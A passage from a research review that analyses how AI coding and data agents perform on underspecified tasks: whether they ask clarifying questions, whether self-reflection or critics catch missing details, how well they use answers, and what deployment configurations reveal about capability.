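Trinh and colleagues then tried to get the agents to ask more questions without changing the models. They added a detailed guide on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave all the agents the custom `ask_human` tool. Every agent improved, and those with built-in question tools made better use of the custom one. Codex rose from 7% to 53% and Claude Code from 3% to 15%.

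The original guide told agents to ask when they could not resolve something from the codebase, so an agent could skip a question whenever it thought the code implied an answer. One change was to tell agents that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough", which raised Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%. This increase must be relative, because Claude Code never scored above 15%. The change therefore accounts for at most about 3 of the 12 percentage points that Claude Code gained overall.

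Closing the loophole did not help Codex, which Trinh and colleagues say was already asking about as many questions as it could. But Codex asked only 0.5 questions per attempt with default settings, so they had presumably made other changes before closing the loophole.

The other change told agents that they "MUST ask" and would fail the task if they didn't, and it kept the ban on inferring answers from the code. With these instructions, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt and reached its 53%. HiL-Bench tasks have 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent that averages 0.5 questions can almost never fill them all, while one that averages 4.7 often can. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt than before, and its pass@3 reached 12%.

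Trinh and colleagues explain the contrast by how readily each agent relies on its own inferences. Claude Code tends to resolve uncertainty by finding a pattern in the code, so instructions that forbid this change its behaviour, but when told to ask, it still weighs that instruction against what it has already inferred. Codex is more open to asking and mainly needs to be told to. This explanation fits the behaviour they observed, though no experiment tested it directly. Codex also ran GPT-5.5 while Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7, so the contrast may come from the models as much as from the harnesses.

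Comparing 53% with 15% also overstates how differently the two agents behaved, because missed gaps compound. Under the assumptions of the earlier pass@3 formula, Codex would have found about 67% of the gaps and Claude Code about 46%.

On the HiL-Bench leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, the two models score almost the same in SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.7% and GPT-5.5 at 39.7%. Claude therefore appears to do much better in a simple research harness than in its developer's own product, even after tuning. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because software tasks are much harder than database tasks on HiL-Bench and the HiL-Dynamics post doesn't give its mix of the two.

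### What "scaffolding does not help" can still mean

In HiL-Dynamics, modern harnesses failed when used as their developers shipped them, which is what Trinh and colleagues mean when they write that the problem "survives modern scaffolding". But new instructions and one extra tool raised Codex's score by 46 points without changing the model's weights. Instructions and tools are part of the harness, so scaffolding can help with missing information.

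Like GPT-5 in *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5.5 asked useful questions only when told to, but it needed no special training. The intent agent in *Ask or Assume?*, another harness change, also helped without training. *CONTRA* (2026) runs alternative versions of a program to find the choices that would change its behaviour, and asks the user only about those. It needs no training, and it improved the selection of questions across four coding agents.

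Better context handling, better tools and a more reliable loop help an agent carry out work it has understood. They may also help it find a missing detail in its environment, but not one that only the user knows. AM-Bench's results fit this, since Codex's 12-point advantage over OpenClaw on complete tasks almost disappeared on incomplete ones. For details that only the user knows, the most helpful harness changes altered when the agent could or had to ask questions, or how it chose them.

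No one has yet found a set of instructions that works for every agent. Trinh and colleagues report that a change that helped one harness could make another worse, and that even their best versions scored well below what agents achieve with full information. They ran these tests in May 2026, and several newer models score above 70% on HiL-Bench in SWE-agent with its ordinary instructions. Stronger models may therefore need less prompting to ask questions, or may make better use of that prompting.

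The tuned instructions would be harder to justify in everyday use. The warning that an agent will fail unless it asks is nearly always accurate on HiL-Bench, but it is false when the user has explained everything. The ban on inference would also make an agent ask about details it could safely infer from the code, like the benign gaps in LHAW. HiL-Dynamics reports no runs on complete tasks with the new instructions, so it is unknown how many unnecessary interruptions would come with Codex's 46 points.

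## Whether self-reflection finds what is missing

An agent that rereads its pit-stop query may notice that it counted some stops twice. Whether it also notices that it made up the threshold depends on what it checks the query against.

### What Reflexion uses as feedback

After each failed attempt, Reflexion has a model write a short lesson for the next one. The harness usually keeps the last one to three lessons, and the agent retries until an evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

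Shinn and colleagues used several kinds of evaluator, and most of them would accept a count based on the wrong threshold. Suppose the agent counts stops under 25 seconds and the user meant 22:

| Evaluator | Task in the original experiments | Likely verdict on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the correct answer | Questions about Wikipedia passages | Wrong |
| A rule that flags repeated actions, or more than 30 actions | ALFWorld, the household game | No problem |
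| Tests that the model writes itself | Programming | Pass, if the tests also assume 25 seconds |
| The model's own judgement | ALFWorld | No problem, if the model thinks 25 is reasonable |

Only the comparison with the correct answer would trigger another attempt, and that works only because someone has already calculated the count using the user's threshold.

### Correcting reasoning without outside feedback

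*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much self-correction depends on such an evaluator. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the models decided whether to keep an answer. In the other, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

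| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds alone | Correct answers used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every score fell when the models had to self-correct without the correct answers, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. When the correct answers were used, the loop stopped once a model was right, so scores could not fall. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so learning that an answer was wrong also ruled out an option. Huang and colleagues found that Reflexion's gains on reasoning questions also depended on using the correct answers.

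They also found a case in which self-correction seemed to work because the original prompt was incomplete. On a test of writing text that meets given constraints, reviewing and revising raised a model's score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the people who wrote the feedback prompt had included details of the task that were missing from the original prompt. When the researchers put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

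Later work traced the difficulty to finding errors. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could fix a mistake once they knew where it was. A review of this research in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) similarly describes outside feedback as especially useful for pinpointing errors that a model might not recognise. *Re-ReST* (2024) trained a separate model to reflect on an agent's attempts, instead of relying on a prompt.

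These results come from old models and don't set a permanent limit. In Li and Shi's coding experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks after criticising its own work without test results. But an agent that noticed 25 seconds has no basis in the request would still be unable to correct the number, although it would know what to ask.

### When the environment reports failure

Reflection can work well if the agent knows that it has failed and can try again. *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports Reflexion results with Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, and SearchQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia.

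| Test | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 66.1% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| ScienceWorld | 12.9% | 17.8% | 20.9% |
| SearchQA | 34.8% | 37.1% | 41.3% |

The 14.6-point gain on ALFWorld is substantial, but the experiment did not test an agent that retried without reflecting. Shinn and colleagues did, and their agent kept solving additional ALFWorld tasks through about the sixth trial without written lessons. Some of the gain in the table therefore probably comes from the extra attempts. In their separate test on Wikipedia questions, written lessons added 8 points beyond the gain from seeing the record of the last attempt.

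An ALFWorld task gives the agent a goal, such as chilling a tomato, but the agent may have to search the room for the tomato. Shinn and colleagues found that lessons helped the agent search more thoroughly over several trials, because it could remember where it had already looked. So reflection can help an agent find information missing from the request, provided the environment contains that information and shows when the task is complete. The same method could help the pit-stop agent find a definition of "quick" in an old report if it were first told that its count was wrong.

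### Complete and incomplete software issues

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing Reflexion with and without missing information. It tests coding agents on the 50 ordinary software issues in SWE-bench Verified Mini and on 100 of the underspecified issues from *Ask or Assume?*. The paper's own method, HiSentinel, adds a small trained critic, which has 1.7 billion parameters in the version shown here.

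| Agent | Method | Ordinary issues | Underspecified issues | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alone | 30% | 23% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder | Reflexion | 34% | 20% | 7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | HiSentinel | 44% | 33% | 4 points |
| Devstral Small 2 | Alone | 20% | 19% | – |
| Devstral Small 2 | Reflexion | 24% | 21% | 2 points |
| Devstral Small 2 | HiSentinel | 30% | 27% | 2 points |
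| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Alone | 60% | 58% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HiSentinel | 66% | 61% | 3 points |

With Qwen3-Coder, Reflexion gained 4 points on ordinary issues and lost 3 on underspecified ones. That is what the first view would predict if reflection improved the code but not the agent's understanding of the request. But the changes amount to two more ordinary issues solved and three fewer underspecified ones. Treating the four scores as independent gives a standard error of

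$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66+0.30\times0.70}{50}+\frac{0.20\times0.80+0.23\times0.77}{100}}\approx0.11$$

The 95% interval for the difference in gains therefore runs from about −15 to 29 points. This may be too wide, because each pair of scores comes from the same issues. When Liu and Han reran agents on hard software issues, 13% of outcomes differed between runs. If outcomes varied that much here and the method had no effect, the margin of error would be about 12 points, and the interval would still include zero. Even then, measuring the difference to within 5 points would take about 400 issues in each condition.

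The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether reflection helps less when information is missing. The drop on underspecified issues also didn't recur with Devstral, which gained 2 points. And the two sets contain different issues, which might explain some of the difference.

The agents could have obtained the missing details, because every method in the comparison could question a simulated user that had the full version of each issue. The user gave only the information that answered the question, with no code or hints. Zhao and colleagues report that the methods they compared with HiSentinel rarely asked, and attribute this to a lack of training in recognising missing information. Reflexion used 38% more tokens than Qwen3-Coder alone on the underspecified issues, but seldom used them to get an answer from the user.

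### A critic that can stop the agent and ask

HiSentinel's critic reads the task, the history and the agent's next action before the harness carries out that action. It can allow the action, send the agent back with a suggested correction, or pause the run and ask the user a question. Reflexion reviews an attempt only after it has ended.

Zhao and colleagues trained the critic on 5,680 decisions from recorded coding sessions. GPT-5.5 labelled each decision, and people removed about a quarter of the proposed interventions as unjustified. During training, a larger model was shown what happened after each action, and the critic had to learn from that model's judgements without seeing the outcomes.

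The added critic raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate by 14 points on ordinary issues and 10 on underspecified ones. A critic of the same size that relied only on a prompt raised the rate by 2 points on ordinary issues and lowered it by 2 on underspecified ones, so having a second model check the work was not enough. Frequent criticism could also do harm. A method that gave advice every five steps intervened 284 times on the ordinary issues, rescuing one issue and spoiling six. HiSentinel intervened 242 times, rescuing eight and spoiling one.

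These results favour the third view's emphasis on training, although Zhao and colleagues trained a critic and left the coding agent unchanged. They also don't separate how much of the gain came from pausing to ask and how much came from correcting the agent's code. HiSentinel improved all three agents' results slightly less on underspecified issues than on ordinary ones, so better coding could account for much of its success. Many of its examples of when to pause also came from sessions in which an agent had asked a useful question, so the critic may be better at recognising gaps that agents already notice than ones they overlook.

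### Four ways to prompt the same model

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues compared four strategies using GPT-5.2 on office tasks with missing details. CodeAct, the simplest, had the agent act by writing code. ReAct had it alternate between thoughts and actions, Reflexion had it assess its work after acting, and Plan & Execute had it write a plan first. The scores are pass@3. The last two columns cover only outcome-critical gaps, which are missing details without which agents had consistently failed.

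| Strategy | All gaps, no user | All gaps, with user | Outcome-critical, no user | Outcome-critical, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 33.8% | 40.3% | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| ReAct | 28.4% | 38.5% | 5.3% | 17.5% |
| Reflexion | 31.3% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Plan & Execute | 31.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% | 18.4% |

CodeAct scored highest overall, both with and without a user, though with a user it led Reflexion by only 0.3 points. Pu and colleagues suggest that elaborate prompting can interfere with how an agent would otherwise explore.

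They also report that Reflexion and Plan & Execute did best on outcome-critical tasks once the agent could ask questions. The differences in success rate are too small to support this. On these 40 tasks, the success rates match 7 out of 40 for two strategies, 7 out of 39 for another and 7 out of 38 for the last. All four strategies probably solved seven tasks, with one or two results missing for Reflexion and Plan & Execute.

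Partial progress, measured by the share of checkpoints passed, provides better evidence. On the outcome-critical tasks, access to the user raised this share from 51.1% to 64.5% with Reflexion and from 52.8% to 59.5% with CodeAct. Reflexion agents asked questions in 68% of runs and CodeAct agents in 74%, so asking in more runs doesn't explain Reflexion's larger gain. Reflexion agents did ask slightly more questions in the runs where they asked any, and reviewing their work may have helped them use the answers.

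Without a user, Reflexion solved none of the outcome-critical tasks, which fits the first view. But the agents' instructions warned that information might be missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether reflection would make an agent notice a gap without that warning. Pu and colleagues also didn't report how each strategy performed on the complete tasks, so readers can't calculate the difference in gains.

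### Planning before acting

A check may be more useful before the agent commits to an assumption. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026) tested this on preparing messy data for analysis. In one example, an agent must calculate S&P 500 returns from a file that lists all the companies for a given date in a single field. If it assumes one company per field, it may extract only the first and produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the index.

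Their harness has the model plan, do the work, verify the result and retry if necessary. The plan sets out the goals, the likely input files and what the answer should cover. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the harness raised the share of relevant data problems that the agent reported from 74% to 90%, and its average score from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman divided the increase in score as follows:

| Source | Change in score | Share of the gain |
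|---|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 | 57% |
| Accepting answers with a formatting fault | +0.087 | 48% |
| Self-critique and retry | +0.011 | 6% |
| Cases that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Planning contributed about nine times as much as self-critique. The exact split is uncertain because the researchers could rescore only about 30% of the runs that had failed because of formatting. They estimated that the formatting fix accounted for between 14% and 71% of the total gain.

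The harness helped more when the request was vague. It raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.95 when the prompt only asked the agent to "clean and prepare this data for analysis", and from 0.72 to 0.89 when the prompt described the task. This suggests a negative difference in gains, as the second view would predict, but the vague condition had only six test cases, compared with 33 for the specific one.

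The agent could find these problems by examining the data, so the result does not cover details that only the user knows. The benefit also depended on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, both weaker than Haiku, gained nothing from the same harness.

The verification step read the submitted answer and the result of a format check, but it ran no new checks on the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman propose adding such checks to give the critic independent evidence.

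### How a critic comes to approve a wrong assumption

Suppose the agent has counted stops under 25 seconds, and a critic reads the request, the database and the query. If nothing there depends on the user's threshold, *T*, the critic is as likely to approve the query when the user meant 22 as when the user meant 25. With 20 equally likely thresholds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T=25\mid\text{approve})=\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid T=25)}{P(\text{approve})}\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{20}$$

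The critic is equally likely to approve the threshold whether it is right or wrong, so approval leaves the chance that it is right at 5%, even if ten such critics approve. If the critic objects and the agent changes 25 to 30, the new threshold also has a 5% chance of being right. Approval is more likely when the same model writes and reviews the query, because a default that seemed natural to the model when writing will probably seem natural when reviewing.

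The critic can do better if it is instructed to find the source of each value in the query instead of judging whether the query looks right. The column name comes from the database and "quick" comes from the request, but the 25 comes from neither. This check doesn't depend on what the user meant, and the critic can then have the agent search for a definition or ask for one. The critic would also have to decide which unsupported choices matter, since almost any query contains some that the user would be happy to leave to the agent, such as the order of the columns.

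## Whether agents use the answers they receive

Suppose the pit-stop agent asks what "quick" means and the user replies "under 22 seconds". The agent can still get the count wrong. It may have built its query around 25 seconds and correct only one of the two places where that number appears, or it may lose track of the reply during a long session. The earlier formula, *U* = *F*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*], ignores this possibility, because it assumes that an agent that learns the threshold partway through does as well as one that read it in the request. Let *s* be the share of its full-information score that an agent keeps when the missing detail arrives during the work. The formula becomes

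$$U=F\,[\,a\,s+(1-a)\,g\,]$$

A low score on an underspecified task can come from a low *a*, a low *s* or both. Neither HiL-Bench's drop nor LHAW's partial recovery shows which is responsible. If obtaining the information were the only difficulty, *s* would be close to 1. The cleanest way to measure *s* is to give agents the answers whether or not they ask.

### A task revealed in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. In one database request, which resembles the pit-stop example, the user first asks for "large stores" and only in later messages explains that a large store is one with more products than average.

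A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, even to a model that never asked a question. The experiment therefore keeps *a* close to 1 and mostly measures *s*. In a control condition, the models received all the pieces in a single message and achieved 95% of their score on the original instructions, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

Across 15 models, splitting the instructions over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving the original instructions all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0. Scores dropped even though the scoring favoured the conversations, where a model could try an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted.

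Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each condition and split the loss into changes in aptitude and unreliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%.

These names can mislead when a task is scored as right or wrong. If a model solves a task in all ten runs with the original instruction but in only six of ten when the information arrives in pieces, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and the whole loss counts as unreliability. The split therefore means that the models could usually still solve a task in some runs. A benchmark that reports pass@3 would hide much of this loss, because an agent that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three.

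### Repeating the facts

Many of the failures began when the model answered too early. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first tried to answer during the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models that answered early had to assume the details they lacked, and they often kept those assumptions after the user contradicted them. Even the correct final answers were longer than correct answers to complete instructions, by 27% on code tasks and 14% on database tasks.

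Laban and colleagues then tested two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. The first repeated all the earlier pieces in each new message. The second ended the conversation with a message that said the previous answers were wrong and listed every piece again.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
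| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full list | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when it received the full list of information at the end of the conversation than when it received the same information in a single opening message. The main difference was the conversation before the list, which contained GPT-4o's own wrong answers. Missing information can't explain the gap, because the list was complete.

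As an easy remedy, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and to paste that summary into a new conversation. A harness could do this automatically, though the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own summary would keep every detail.

Telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask questions, raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2. Instructions to ask helped Codex far more in HiL-Dynamics, but Codex learned nothing there unless it asked, whereas GPT-4o's user volunteered every detail.

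Longer reasoning did not prevent the drop in scores either. The two models that the study classes as reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, kept 64% and 61% of their original scores, while the other 13 kept an average of 61%. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. However, the study compares different models instead of one model at two effort settings, and all the models are now old.

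### Coding agents that have someone to ask

Ambig-SWE's Interaction condition measures *a* and *s* together, because the agent must ask for the missing details and then use them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 both reached about 80% of their full-information scores, and DeepSeek-V2 reached 59%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated how much information each model gained from the answers by measuring how far they shifted a numerical representation of its information about the task. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models differ in how well they integrate answers. But both models kept about 80% of their full-information scores, so a simpler explanation is that Haiku is worse at programming. In the formula, the two models differ more in *F* than in *s*.

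Qwen 3 Coder is a better example of an agent that doesn't use the answers it receives. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code again until it found the same files. It also solved a slightly smaller share of the issues where it received file locations than of the issues where it didn't.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates getting answers from using them. In each of its 480 tasks, an agent must build a whole software project from a short, vague product request. The complete specification is about 25 times as long as the request, and the agent can recover the missing parts by asking a simulated user up to 16 questions. GPT-5.5 obtained 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 obtained 69.6%, but their projects passed only 37.2% and 38.2% of the tests.

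To remove the need to ask, Peng and colleagues added all the stored questions and answers to the opening request on 50 of the smaller projects. All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 still did worse than with the original specification, four of the six tested. Since there was no conversation to confuse them, the remaining loss probably comes from having to assemble a coherent design from scattered answers. Small differences in content could also explain some of it, although a model that compared the two versions judged them equivalent for all 50 projects.

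### Requirements that agents forget

Developers rarely give all the missing details at once. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user behaves like a terse senior developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time. The benchmark adapts 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and keeps their original tests.

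Raghavendra and colleagues compared this user with a more cooperative one that supplies the requirements when the agent asks. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model | Complete request | Cooperative user | Gradual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
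| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For Opus and GPT-5.5, at least three quarters of the drop had already appeared with the cooperative user, so the slow release of requirements explains only a small part of it. A second set of runs with a different model playing the gradual user brought the two models' averages to 26.7% and 24.7%. Sonnet's small changes may be due to chance, since each task is worth 1.3 points and the researchers ran the complete requests only once.

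The stronger agents found out most of what the user wanted. A judge model compared their code with a list of goals drawn from the full request, and GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. Some agents covered over 80% in their first plan, before the user had supplied the details. Kimi did much worse because it usually submitted its work after the first correction.

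An agent can address 90% of the goals and still fail the tests because it missed one requirement. A model labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%, and requirements the user never mentioned made up 12%.

The forgotten requirements are direct evidence of a low *s*. The bugs are harder to interpret because even the best agents failed about half of the tasks when they had the complete request. Without labels for those failures, we can't tell how many bugs the conversation caused.

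### When missing information is the main problem

Ma and colleagues ran their own full-information experiment and reached a different conclusion, that the primary bottleneck is missing information rather than the ability to carry out the work. They gave four models the complete specification of 56 software tasks at the start and compared the results with runs in which the models had to question a simulated user in text. The productivity score was 2.3 to 10.6 times as high with the complete specification.

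The size of that effect depends heavily on the design. The score measures how closely the agent's changes resemble a reference solution, and doesn't require the code to pass any tests. The full specification also names the files and functions to edit, so the agent doesn't have to search for them and is steered towards the reference solution. GPT-5-mini's score increased by the largest factor, but it was only 0.031 without the specification.

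The simulated users were also hard to learn from. One type replied "I don't know" to anything technical, another answered only multiple-choice questions, and a third refused to answer messages with more than one question, so an agent could ask constantly and still have a low *a*.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the user with a cooperative planner, a model that held the full specification, shared a plan at the start and answered questions. Two of the models attempted the software tasks in both experiments:

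| Model | Difficult user | Cooperative planner | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.135 | 0.298 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 0.196 | 0.285 |

With the planner, Seed-OSS reached 94% of its full-information score and Qwen reached 69%. The opening plan may have supplied much of the missing information at once, but the agents could evidently use information from someone else. Most of their loss with the difficult users therefore seems to come from failing to obtain the missing information.

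These results are consistent with ICAE-Bench and SWE-Interact. When an agent gets few answers, giving it the specification can multiply its score. Once it has most of the answers, the remaining failures come mainly from forgetting requirements, combining them badly or writing faulty code.

### How the value of an answer falls with delay

An answer can also arrive too late to be of much use. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested this on 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW. They switched off the agent's question tool and inserted the missing detail as a message from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the agent took with full information. The scores are pass@3:

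| Benchmark and gap | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
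| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work restored almost all of the lost performance, while learning it after 30% restored only a quarter. Learning a missing input also helped less when it came later, though its benefit was smaller from the start. At 30% and 50%, the benefit was about one more success among 28 pairings of task and model, although the abstract describes input answers as useful through roughly the halfway point.

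On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers beat no answer in all three rows, which contradicts the abstract's further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. This is partly because some of those tasks took a single action with full information, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. The samples are also small. The steep fall for goals on MCP-Atlas, from 0.78 to 0.50, amounts to a difference of five pairings out of 18. On the office tasks in TheAgentCompany, agents did so poorly even with full information that timing made little visible difference.

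To explain the decline, Gulati and colleagues propose that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing detail. If *V*(*t*) is the value of an answer at time *t* and *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depend on that detail, then

$$V(t)\leq V(0)\,[\,1-C(t)\,]$$

An agent that doesn't know whether the user wants a count or a chart may have to discard nearly all its work when it finds out. If it learns late what the user means by "quick", it only has to change one line of the query and can keep what it has learned about the tables. The inequality assumes that agents can't undo committed work, which is too strict for a query that the agent can edit and run again. The ability to revise earlier work may also help explain why late answers kept so much of their value on SWE-Bench Pro.

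When an answer arrives late, the agent wastes effort even if it recovers. On MCP-Atlas, when the answer came 10% of the way through a run, 38% of the agent's earlier actions were ones that agents with full information never took. This share rose to 53% when the answer came 90% of the way through. The agent may still have learned something useful about its environment from some of those actions.

Agents that choose when to ask questions tend to ask late. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A method that makes an agent ask more often could therefore raise *a* but help little if the questions come after the agent has settled on the wrong goal.

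### Where ordinary improvements still help

Better coding, more compute or a better harness can raise *F*, and the formula shows how much of that gain reaches an underspecified task. Suppose again that higher reasoning effort raises *F* from 60% to 75%, with *g* at 5%, and that the agent keeps 80% of its full-information score when it gets an answer:

| Share of runs with an answer, *a* | *U*, low effort | *U*, high effort | Gain |
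|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 1.9 points |
| 90% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 10.9 points |

The same improvement helps the agent that usually gets an answer almost six times as much. Raising *s* from 80% to 100% at low effort would help that agent about as much, adding 10.8 points.

ICAE-Bench reports several gains of this sort. On the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the tests when its reasoning was limited to 8,000 tokens and 40.0% when it could decide how long to reason. It obtained almost the same share of the hidden requirements both times (63.8% and 63.3%), so any improvement came from how it used them. Turning on Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning raised its pass rate from 26.7% to 36.6%, though Peng and colleagues don't report whether it also obtained more requirements.

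The harness made a larger difference. GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the tests in Claude Code and 31.5% in OpenHands, although it obtained slightly more of the requirements in OpenHands. The other five models also did better in Claude Code. A harness that edits files, runs commands and tracks the work more reliably can therefore help with an incomplete request if the agent can get the missing details.

Giving GLM-5.1 example test cases as files it could run immediately produced the largest gain, raising its pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it recovered slightly fewer hidden requirements with the files than without them. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to the model being able to check its code while writing it. Some of the gain may also come from having every example from the start, since an agent without the files might not have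 asked for them all.

By contrast, allowing more questions did not always help. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests with a limit of eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, even though it obtained the most requirements with 24. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the extra information brought no visible benefit.

The failures in SWE-Interact suggest that an agent that already gets answers to its questions could be helped by a harness that keeps every requirement in one list and checks the finished code against it, but Raghavendra and colleagues did not test one. The ICAE-Bench comparisons did not repeat each change of reasoning or harness with the complete specification, so they don't show how the gains differ between underspecified and fully specified tasks.

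## What a deployment configuration shows about an agent's capability

A benchmark score comes from a deployment configuration, which is a model together with its harness, prompts, tools, effort setting and channel to the user. Treating the score as a measure of the model alone can lead people to expect too much or too little of it. Suppose the pit-stop agent answers 90% of database questions correctly when they define every term. A team that asks it for "quick" stops without defining "quick" should expect much lower accuracy. If the same agent scores 5% on questions with undefined terms in a harness that gives it no way to ask the user, an evaluator may be wrong to conclude that the model can't handle vague requests. It might have asked what threshold counts as quick if it could.

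### How clean the test tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

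According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind this figure are self-contained and well specified, and programs can score them. METR designs them this way to be fair to agents and people with no background on a project, but warns that they are "cleaner" than most paid work. None of the tasks behind the January estimate involved a conversation with a person, so a long time horizon doesn't show that an agent would notice a missing requirement or ask about it.

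Some evidence suggests that agents score lower on less tidy work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty and limited resources, and reported much lower performance on the messier ones. However, a messy task can still state everything the agent needs.

When METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on clean tasks, neither product appeared to beat METR's default harnesses. This result may not hold for vague requests, since the ranking of harnesses in AM-Bench changed when information was missing.

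### What a low score leaves open

Capability elicitation means adjusting a trained model's prompts, tools, harness and computation to find out what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as adding a command line, choosing among several responses and having copies of a model criticise one another. According to the institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

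If *S*(*c*) is a model's expected score in configuration *c*, its score under the best elicitation is

$$E=\max_c S(c)$$

Any one configuration gives only a lower limit on *E*. In HiL-Dynamics, for example, Codex reached 7% by default and 53% after changes to its instructions and question tool. Failure in one configuration is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless evaluators have also tried the obvious alternatives.

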